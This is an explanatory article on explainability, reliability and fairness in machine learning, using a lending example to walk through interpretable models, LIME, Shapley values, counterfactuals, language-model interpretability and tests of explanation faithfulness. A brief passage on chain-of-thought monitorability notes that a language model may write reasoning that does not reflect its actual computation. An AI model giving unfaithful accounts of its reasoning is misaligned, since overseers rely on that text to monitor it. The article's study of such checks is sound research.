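# Explainability, reliability and fairness constraints in machine learning, and their effect on trust and accountability

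## The three properties and the two outcomes they are meant to produce

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such rules to help decide who gets a loan, a scan, a job interview or a benefits investigation. Three research programmes try to make the rules suitable for these decisions. Explainability research aims to give people an account of how a system reaches its outputs. Reliability research aims to keep a system performing correctly in actual use. Fairness research sets limits on how differently a system may treat groups of people.

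Supporters of this work usually expect it to lead people to trust the systems and to make the organisations using them answer for the decisions. Whether it does either is an empirical question, and one can happen without the other.

### From data to a decision

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with data, a table of past borrowers with facts such as income, debts and years in the current job. Each row also has a label, the recorded outcome to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts a rule to make its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. The finished rule is the model. It uses the facts about a new applicant to produce a score, such as an estimated 0.74 probability of repayment.

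To turn a score into a decision, the lender has to choose a threshold, the score above which it approves the loan. This applicant gets her loan at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8, although nothing about her or the model has changed. With a higher threshold, the lender makes fewer bad loans but refuses more people who would have repaid. The lender cannot choose the threshold from the data alone, because the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom. The lender also has to choose the label, and "repaid in full" would produce a different model from "never missed a payment", even with the same borrowers.

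The confusion matrix sorts the decisions into four cells. With repayment as the predicted outcome, a true positive is an approved applicant who would repay, and a false positive is an approved applicant who would not. A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative is a refused applicant who would not have.

Suppose this imaginary lender has 1,000 applicants from two groups. Group A has 600, of whom 480 would repay; group B has 400, of whom 240 would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

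| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 432 | 48 | 36 | 84 | 600 |
| Group B | 216 | 24 | 48 | 112 | 400 |
| Both | 648 | 72 | 84 | 196 | 1,000 |

Whether these counts amount to fair treatment depends on the fairness measure used. The table also includes false negatives and true negatives, which a real lender cannot count from its own records because it does not normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

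### Where the three programmes began

Reliability is the oldest of the three concerns. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace it to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate "computers" (then people) do the same calculation by different methods. The electronic machines of the late 1940s and early 1950s had rather unreliable parts, so engineers triplicated components and took the majority output. John von Neumann, Claude Shannon and others developed the theory of building reliable logic from less reliable components.

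In 1980 a joint committee of two professional bodies set out to standardize the vocabulary of dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the mature version, in which a dependable system delivers service that "can justifiably be trusted". Reliability, meaning continuity of correct service, is one attribute of dependability, alongside others such as safety and availability. The paper also identifies two ways a service can fail, by departing from its specification or by following a specification that described the job badly. The second is a particular problem for machine learning because data and labels largely take the place of a specification, so a lender's model can reproduce its labels faithfully and still be wrong for the job.

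DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made explainability the subject of a large organised programme. It formulated the programme in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented it to prospective research teams in August 2016, and the work ran from 2017 to 2021. The problem was older than the programme. Early AI systems reasoned by explicit logic and could print a trace of their steps, but the newer models that outperformed them were opaque.

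*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) states the program's goal as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst, who must decide which of a system's many alerts to report. Eleven teams built models and interfaces, and another team worked on the psychology of explanation. DARPA held that explainability could not be judged from the model alone, so the evaluation plan called for experiments in which people did a task with explanations, without them, with partial ones, and with an ordinary opaque system for comparison.

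The fairness programme began with *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a one-day workshop that Hardt and Barocas (2014) organised at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 12 December 2014. Earlier that year, a White House review of big data had warned that data-driven decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The workshop abstract covered how a classifier could stay accurate while avoiding discriminatory bias, how to define fairness formally in a meaningful way, and whether anyone could test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. It also included a call for classifiers that people could interpret, so the programmes overlapped from the start.

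The community that formed around these meetings also worried about accountability. It feared that people might justify serious decisions by saying only "the algorithm made me do it," according to a description that the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces. By February 2018 the workshops had grown into a full conference, now called ACM FAccT, which expected over 450 people at its first meeting.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

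Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or approving the loan that a model recommends. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from social psychology: beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with their tendency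 to follow AI advice.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See open with pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They contrast these cases with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

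Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer accepts all 1,000 of the imaginary model's recommendations. She is right 844 times, but she also approves 84 loans that will default and refuses 72 people who would have repaid. Perfectly appropriate reliance would mean accepting the 844 correct recommendations and overruling the 156 wrong ones. Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance.

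Trust in a model can depend on more than its overall accuracy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. An explanation then reveals that the model is right more often about some sub-populations than others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but a user now has grounds to trust it on certain cases because they can tell which predictions are more likely to be correct.

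The same paper treats risk as a precondition of trust, and the risk differs from person to person. The loan officer risks lending to a borrower who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserved or charged a higher interest rate on it. So a lender that builds its staff's confidence in the model has done nothing to build the applicant's. Jacovi and colleagues discuss the applicant's trust only when she can choose whether to use the model, and many borrowers have no such choice. For them, it matters more what they can do about a bad decision.

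Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Reliability is only part of it. *Update Opacity* (2026) notes that European policy and related standards add qualities such as transparency, privacy and human oversight, and quotes an international standard that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way." A model that performed perfectly but that nobody could check would not meet this definition. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), in its review of papers from FAccT and a sister conference on AI ethics, finds that some researchers have shifted towards placing trustworthiness partly in the institutions around a system. This view has some merit, but it extends the term to the conduct of the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), for which "accountability" is a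 better word.

### Accountability

The definition of accountability that has most influenced writing on algorithms comes from the study of European government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is bad. In the lending case, the actor is the company, and the forum might be a financial regulator or a court. The conduct includes choosing the label, setting the threshold, and leaving the model running after complaints came in. The model cannot be the actor because it cannot owe anyone a justification or pay a fine.

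This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can put pressure on the minister who can.

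Accountability has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes the mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what a company might mean if it called itself accountable to say that it behaves well. Dependability engineers use the word more narrowly, for a trustworthy record of who performed an operation. Such a record would help a regulator question the lender, but it would not oblige the lender to reply.

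*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists what must be specified to apply the accountability relation to a machine-learning system: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. It also discusses four obstacles that Helen Nissenbaum, one of its authors, described in 1996. Many people contribute to a system, so blame for any one harm is hard to place. Developers pass off errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and software firms own their products while disclaiming liability for them. A refused applicant could face all four obstacles at once if one firm trained the model, another supplied the credit data, a manager set the threshold and an officer clicked "refuse".

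The forum may also not represent the applicant. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, arguing that people need a way to have harms recognised and to seek redress. If the public were left out, a lender and its regulator could satisfy each other without hearing any applicant's complaint.

People can trust a system without any of this in place. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and reports on public attitudes and found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI itself; patients may trust a diagnostic system partly because they trust the health service. Customers could likewise trust a well-liked lender's model even if no regulator had ever examined it. Conversely, a regulator can question and fine a lender whose customers all think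 it is dishonest. Holding someone to account can even destroy trust. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who went before two courts over allegations of nepotism and corruption, and whose public image was ruined by the publicity.

### The chain from property to outcome

DARPA's programme had a causal story of its own. An explanation improves the user's mental model of the system, a better mental model may improve the user's performance, and these together lead to appropriate trust. That story stops at the user. Stretched to cover reliability, fairness and accountability as well, the claim has five links:

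1. The property holds. The lender's explanations match what the model computes, or its error rates stay where testing put them, or the difference between groups A and B stays within a limit.
2. Someone can verify this, which takes access to the model, the data or the outcomes.
3. Users or overseers learn of it in a form they can understand.
4. They act on it. The loan officer overrules a bad recommendation, or the regulator opens a case.
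5. Someone answers for failures, by justifying the decision, reversing it, or paying for it.

Each link needs its own evidence, because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A technical test can establish that an explanation is accurate without showing that any loan officer understood it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) used 90 studies to test the common assumption that explainability raises trust. Even strong support for that assumption would not show whether the systems deserved the trust or whether anyone was held accountable for their mistakes.

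The later links can also occur without the earlier ones. A persuasive but false explanation can win trust for a model that lacks explainability altogether. A court can order a lender to compensate an applicant even if nobody at the lender ever read an explanation. Cooper and colleagues report the view, common among those who apply Bovens to algorithms, that explainability is necessary for accountability but does not amount to it. Even the claim that it is necessary needs some care, because the lender must explain its conduct to the forum, and an account of the model's arithmetic may be only a small part of that explanation.

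If trust requires risk, results from volunteers who judge invented loan applications for a small fee may not hold for loan officers whose banks lose money when they are wrong.

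## How explanations of a model are produced

A developer can explain a model's output in two ways. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to see how it reaches its output. The other is to train any kind of model and then apply a separate method that produces a post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc methods exist because many accurate models are black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses that term for a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret.

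### Rule lists and scoring systems

The simplest interpretable models can be written in a few lines. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. The CORELS algorithm learned these rules from Florida data. On that data, their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to score risk from more than 130 factors.

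A scoring system adds up points instead. Another of Rudin's examples estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for having at least five, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total converts to a risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
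|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Anyone can check the risk calculation by hand. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has one point for arrests and one for age, so the risk is 73.1%. The same person released at 30 would have one point and a risk of 50.0%.

Both models look handmade, but an algorithm chose every item in them. For rule lists it searches for the model that minimises

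$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The developer sets λ, the penalty for each added rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Scoring systems use a similar objective but also require points to be whole numbers. The search is computationally hard, though specialised solvers can solve moderately sized problems within minutes.

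### Generalised additive models

In the scoring system above, a person of 25 and a person of 39 get the same points for age. A generalised additive model (GAM) removes this crudeness by giving each feature its own curve. Scoring systems are a special case of linear models, and linear models are a special case of GAMs, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lays out. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the usual form is

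$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here p is the probability of repayment and the left-hand side is its log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The constant β₀ is the starting value. Each f is a shape function, which turns the value of one feature, such as income, into an amount to add or subtract. A reader can plot each function and see, for instance, where extra income stops raising the score.

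The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is a modern GAM. It grew out of work such as *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), which compared ways of fitting the curves, or shape functions, including small decision trees. Training starts with flat shape functions. The algorithm fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's shape function. It then moves to the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. Because every tree uses only one feature, the trees for income can be added together into a single lookup table. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) describes the EBM as assigning a constant contribution within each band of a feature and summing these contributions. The EBM can also include a few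 pairwise terms, such as f(income, debt), which a reader can inspect as a heatmap.

Take the imaginary lender's applicant, whose estimated probability of repayment was 0.74. If the lender's model were an EBM, her score might break down like this:

| Term | Her value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +0.95 |
| Income | 52,000 | +0.60 |
| Debt | 18,000 | −0.70 |
| Years in current job | 4 | +0.30 |
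| Income and debt together | | −0.10 |
| Total | | +1.05 |

A log-odds of 1.05 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.05), or 0.74. The loan officer can see that debt lowered the score the most. The breakdown is exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out, because the model calculated the score by this addition.

The form alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise surfaces EBMs learn can have contours so irregular that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against domain knowledge. The curves can also depend on which algorithm fits the model. If people with long service tend to have high incomes, two algorithms can attribute different shares of the prediction to each feature and still predict about equally well. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that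 different GAM algorithms led to different insights about the same data. So curves that describe the model exactly may still be a poor guide to why people repay loans.

### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. In her view, a post-hoc explanation can't match the black box everywhere, because one that did could replace it. People also need to combine a model's score with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission. Complicated inputs also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

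Rudin also argues that black boxes are usually no more accurate than interpretable models. DARPA's call for proposals for its explainability programme included a graph of accuracy falling as interpretability rises, but she objects that the graph was not based on data. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model, which is interpretable, won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no performance difference between black boxes and interpretable models on that data.

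Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. For a finite dataset, there are often many models with nearly the best possible accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this only as a reason to look for one, and it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular dataset.

Additive models do lose accuracy on some tasks, because they can't represent an effect that depends on many features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs trade accuracy for readability on datasets where such high-order interactions dominate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures the loss in one experiment using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box reached 0.917, a GAM reached 0.900,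 and a predictor built purely from post-hoc explanations of the black box reached 0.895. The paper concludes that a lender could keep the accurate model, explain it afterwards, and lose little of what the GAM would have shown. That seems too generous to post-hoc methods, because the gap between 0.917 and 0.895 is the part of the black box's skill that the explanations left out. Going by its description, the GAM also had no pairwise terms, so an EBM might have come closer to the black box.

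Broader comparisons on tabular data (spreadsheet-like data, one row per case) have mixed results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. It found that neither GAMs nor neural networks were consistently better, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features.

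TabArena is less kind to the EBM. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 models on 51 carefully chosen datasets and rated them by Elo, the system that ranks chess players. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. Their second measure, improvability, is how much lower the best method's error was than the given model's, averaged over datasets. These are the results after tuning:

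| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1450 | 9.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1409 | 9.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 1150 | 15.9% |

CatBoost's lead of 239 points over the EBM implies that it would win on about 80% of datasets. Since then, tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on a huge variety of tables, have taken the lead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1866 for the company's new model on the same benchmark and 1382 for tuned CatBoost, which implies a win rate of about 94%. The EBM is missing from that table, and Elo ratings depend on which models are compared, so ratings from different years can't be subtracted from each other. Still, the claim that black boxes offer no advantage was easier to defend in 2018.

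However, a model can top a leaderboard by a tiny amount. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that predict heart disease from survey answers. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439, and a tabular foundation model called TabICL 0.8440. These differences are well within the 0.005 margin that the researchers had chosen in advance as too small to matter. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

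A developer who has decided to use an interpretable model still has to test several. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment. The average accuracy lost across benchmarks by using an interpretable model is therefore of limited use to a lender. The lender can train an EBM and a black box on its own data and compare them. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report that comparison.

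### LIME

When a developer keeps a black-box model, the common post-hoc methods explain it by querying it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, lists three main types of explanation for people making decisions. Feature attributions show how much each input contributed to the output, counterfactuals show what change would alter the output, and example-based explanations show similar past cases. LIME and Shapley values produce feature attributions.

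LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The idea is that a model may be very complicated overall and yet close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case. The method needs the black box f, the case to explain, and some data showing what values the features normally take. It then works as follows:

1. Generate several thousand variations on the applicant, with a different income here and a different debt there.
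2. Run each variation z through the black box and record its score f(z).
3. Give each variation a weight π(z) that is large if it resembles the applicant and close to zero if it doesn't.
4. Fit a simple linear model g, usually limited to a handful of features, by minimising the weighted error

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

The output is the list of coefficients of g. A negative coefficient on debt means that, among applicants like this one, more debt goes with a lower score.

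The explanation depends heavily on what counts as "like this one". Suppose the lender's black box gives a score of 0.80 for any debt up to 20,000, lowers it steadily to 0.50 at 30,000, and keeps it there for larger debts. The applicant owes 18,000. If the weights fade out within 1,000 of her debt, all the variations that matter score 0.80 and debt gets a coefficient of zero. If the weights extend to 30,000, debt gets a clearly negative coefficient. Both lines fit their neighbourhoods, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either width. The explanation also depends on how many features g may use and how the method generates variations. Because the variations are random, two runs of LIME can give different explanations unless the sample is large.

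### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in the 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the features are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for one applicant and the average score.

For every subset S of the features, the method needs a value v(S), the expected score when only those features are known. For example, a model might score applicants from 0 to 100 using two features, income and debt. The average score is 50. For one applicant, the expected score is 60 when only her income is known, 40 when only her debt is known, and 70 when both are known. The method adds the features in every possible order and measures how much each one changes the expected score when it is added.

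| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = +10 | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Debt, then income | 70 − 40 = +30 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | +20 | 0 |

Income receives 20 and debt receives 0. They add up to 20, the distance from the average score of 50 to her score of 70, and Shapley values always add up in this way. With n features, the general formula for feature i is

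$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The Shapley value of her debt is zero because the effects of learning it average to zero over the two orders. The model still uses debt. With her income known, leaving out her debt lowers the score from 70 to 60, so she would lose the loan if the lender approves only applicants above 65.

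The cancellation happens because the two features interact. Income alone raises the score by 10 and debt alone lowers it by 10, which together would leave it at 50. The actual score is 70, so the combination adds another 20. Perhaps a large debt looks bad when a person's income is unknown but suggests a good credit history when the person is known to earn a lot. The Shapley method splits the extra 20 equally between the features, which brings income to 20 and debt to 0. An additive model with a pairwise term could have shown the three effects separately, as +10, −10 and +20, so a reader would have seen the interaction.

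The result depends on several choices, most of all on how "unknown" is defined, because most models can't run with the debt left blank. One option is to fill in debts drawn from all applicants and average the scores. Another is to draw them only from applicants with similar incomes. If a model uses income and ignores postcode, but the two are correlated, the first option gives postcode a value of exactly zero, while the second can give it a substantial value because postcode helps predict income. The result also depends on the comparison group, since an applicant's income may count in her favour when she is compared with the average applicant but against her when she is compared with people the bank approved.

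Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets or reduces the computation by using the structure of a particular kind of model, such as decision trees.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the case that would have produced a different decision. Rudin's example is a refused applicant who would have qualified with 1,000 dollars less debt. The method needs the model, the applicant's data x, the desired outcome, and a measure of distance d between two sets of data. It searches for

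$$\text{the } x' \text{ that minimises } d(x, x') \text{ among all } x' \text{ with } f(x') \text{ above the threshold}$$

If the model is differentiable, as neural networks are, the search can use its gradient to find changes that raise the score. Otherwise, the software can try different changes and keep the smallest one that works. The result is an altered version of the applicant's data, and the explanation is the list of differences from the original.

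A person can search for a counterfactual by hand with the EBM above. The lender's threshold is a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. The applicant's log-odds are 1.05, so the lender refuses her, and she needs another 0.34 to be approved. Suppose the next lower band of debt contributes −0.35 instead of −0.70, and the pairwise term stays the same. Paying down her debt to reach that band would raise her log-odds to 1.40, which is above the threshold. If a few more years in her job would also add 0.35, that is a second, equally correct counterfactual.

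The distance measure determines which change an applicant is told about. Three years and 3,000 dollars have no common unit, so developers often divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. This makes the changes comparable, but it doesn't reflect how hard each one is for a particular applicant, and Rudin objects that the "minimal" change may differ from one person to the next. The developer must also rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, and decide whether linked features should change together. For example, three more years in a job also make a person three years older, which a search that changes one feature at a time will miss.

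A counterfactual shows an applicant one set of changes that would move them across the model's decision threshold, but very little about the rest of the model. Lawyers have taken an interest in counterfactuals partly because a company can provide them without disclosing how its model works.

### Large language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates what should come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has too many internal numbers for anyone to read it as they would a scoring system. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals only require changing the input and recording the output, so they also work on language models, though less well.

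Suppose a bank asks a language model to read an applicant's letter and answer "approve" or "refuse". An analyst can delete sentences, record how the probability of "approve" changes, and compute LIME coefficients or Shapley values for the sentences. Even a 20-sentence letter has over a million subsets of sentences, and each requires a run of a large model, so the analyst would have to sample. Letters with missing sentences may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the model writes a page of advice instead of one word, the analyst must first choose a score to explain, such as the probability of producing the same page again. A counterfactual becomes a small edit to the letter that changes the answer, but adding the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse the meaning, so the distance between two letters is much harder to define than the distance between two rows of a table.

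These methods link parts of the input to the output and leave out the steps in between. Language models can also write about their own reasoning. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term self-explanation for text in which a model justifies its own output. A language model feeds each token it writes back in as input for the next one, so its answer depends partly on any reasoning it wrote first. If it writes "refuse" and then gives reasons, those reasons can't have affected the answer.

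Developers now train models to write long reasoning before they answer, and some let users read it, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on sufficiently hard tasks these models need the written text as working memory, so some of their computation has to pass through it. On easier tasks the network can do the work internally and write something else, so researchers have to test whether the text is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed.

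The internal work is the subject of mechanistic interpretability, which Afroogh and colleagues define as identifying how a network's components work together to produce its predictions. As the model reads a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. One common approach trains a second, simpler network to rewrite each list h as a sum of a few reusable patterns:

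$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m, \quad \text{with most of the } a\text{'s equal to zero}$$

The patterns d are called features, though they differ from the features in a loan table, and each a measures how active its feature is. Researchers find the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". Then they check the label by turning the feature up or down and observing what the model writes. The results depend on how many features they allow, how strongly they push the a's towards zero, and who does the labelling. The sum also never reproduces h perfectly, so the explanation leaves out some of the computation.

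Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied a version of this to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered "Austin", features for Texas became active, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

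Afroogh and colleagues are sceptical of post-hoc explanations for ordinary users, but they want this kind of analysis to continue as a technical tool for specialists. They warn that the internal logic it uncovers may itself be complex. A bank's engineers might use it to find out why a model misreads certain letters, but an applicant the bank refused would learn little from a diagram of several hundred features.

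## How explanations are tested, and how they fail

A loan applicant who is told she was refused because of her debt can't tell whether that is true, and often the loan officer can't either. Researchers test explanations for faithfulness (accuracy about what the model computed), stability and usefulness. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when nothing important changes, for example when the software runs a second time or the applicant earns one dollar more. It is useful if it helps people do some task better, such as predicting the model's next decision or finding a fault.

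An explanation can pass one test and fail others. Software that printed "income mattered most" for every applicant would be perfectly stable and often false. A printout of a neural network's millions of weights would be faithful but useless to a loan officer. A rule of thumb might help her predict most of the model's decisions but leave out the factor that decided a particular case.

Faithfulness can conflict with stability. In the earlier example, the black box's score starts to fall once debt passes 20,000. An extra dollar of debt doesn't change the score of an applicant who owes 19,900, but it lowers the score of one who owes 20,100, so a faithful explanation of debt's effect must differ between these two nearly identical applicants. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could sharply alter some explanations while the model's prediction stayed the same. Such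 instability makes the explanations hard to use, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

### Deleting features and randomising weights

If an explanation correctly identifies the features that mattered, deleting them should change the output. A tester deletes the top-ranked features by replacing them with neutral values, then compares the drop in score with the effect of deleting features at random. In the two-feature loan model used to illustrate Shapley values, deleting income lowers the applicant's score from 70 to 40, while deleting debt lowers it only to 60. The Shapley values rank income first, so they pass this test.

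Deletion can also mislead the tester. An image with its most important patch greyed out looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues (2019) addressed this by deleting the features from the whole dataset and retraining the model, a procedure called "remove and retrain". Many popular methods then did no better than a random ranking. But the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use post-hoc explanations where they have no access to the underlying model.

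Randomisation tests destroy what a model has learned and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied them to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model's output. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, didn't change even after this destroyed what the network had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

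Other methods gave a less clear result. Integrated Gradients multiplies a measure of the model's sensitivity by the input, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network had been randomized. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost immediately, which a person comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. The maps from the failing methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these methods had scored well on other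 metrics.

Researchers still use the randomisation test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier. The test can only rule methods out, since a map that changes with the weights may still be wrong. Failures should also be interpreted with care, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

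### Planting a known cause

The two-object images are an example of a stronger kind of test, in which the tester builds the true cause into the model and checks whether the explanation finds it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that labelled Florida defendants high or low risk purely by race. For one defendant, LIME correctly identified race as the cause, giving it a coefficient of −0.42, while the other features averaged zero. However, a planted cause is usually simple and strong, and a method that finds it might miss one of many weak influences in a real model.

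### Asking people to predict the model

An explanation that conveys how a model works should help people predict what it will do, which researchers call simulatability. In a typical experiment, participants study some of the model's decisions and predict new ones, then repeat the exercise after seeing explanations. Researchers measure how much their accuracy improves. They have to hide the explanations for the new cases, or at least make sure they don't give away the output.

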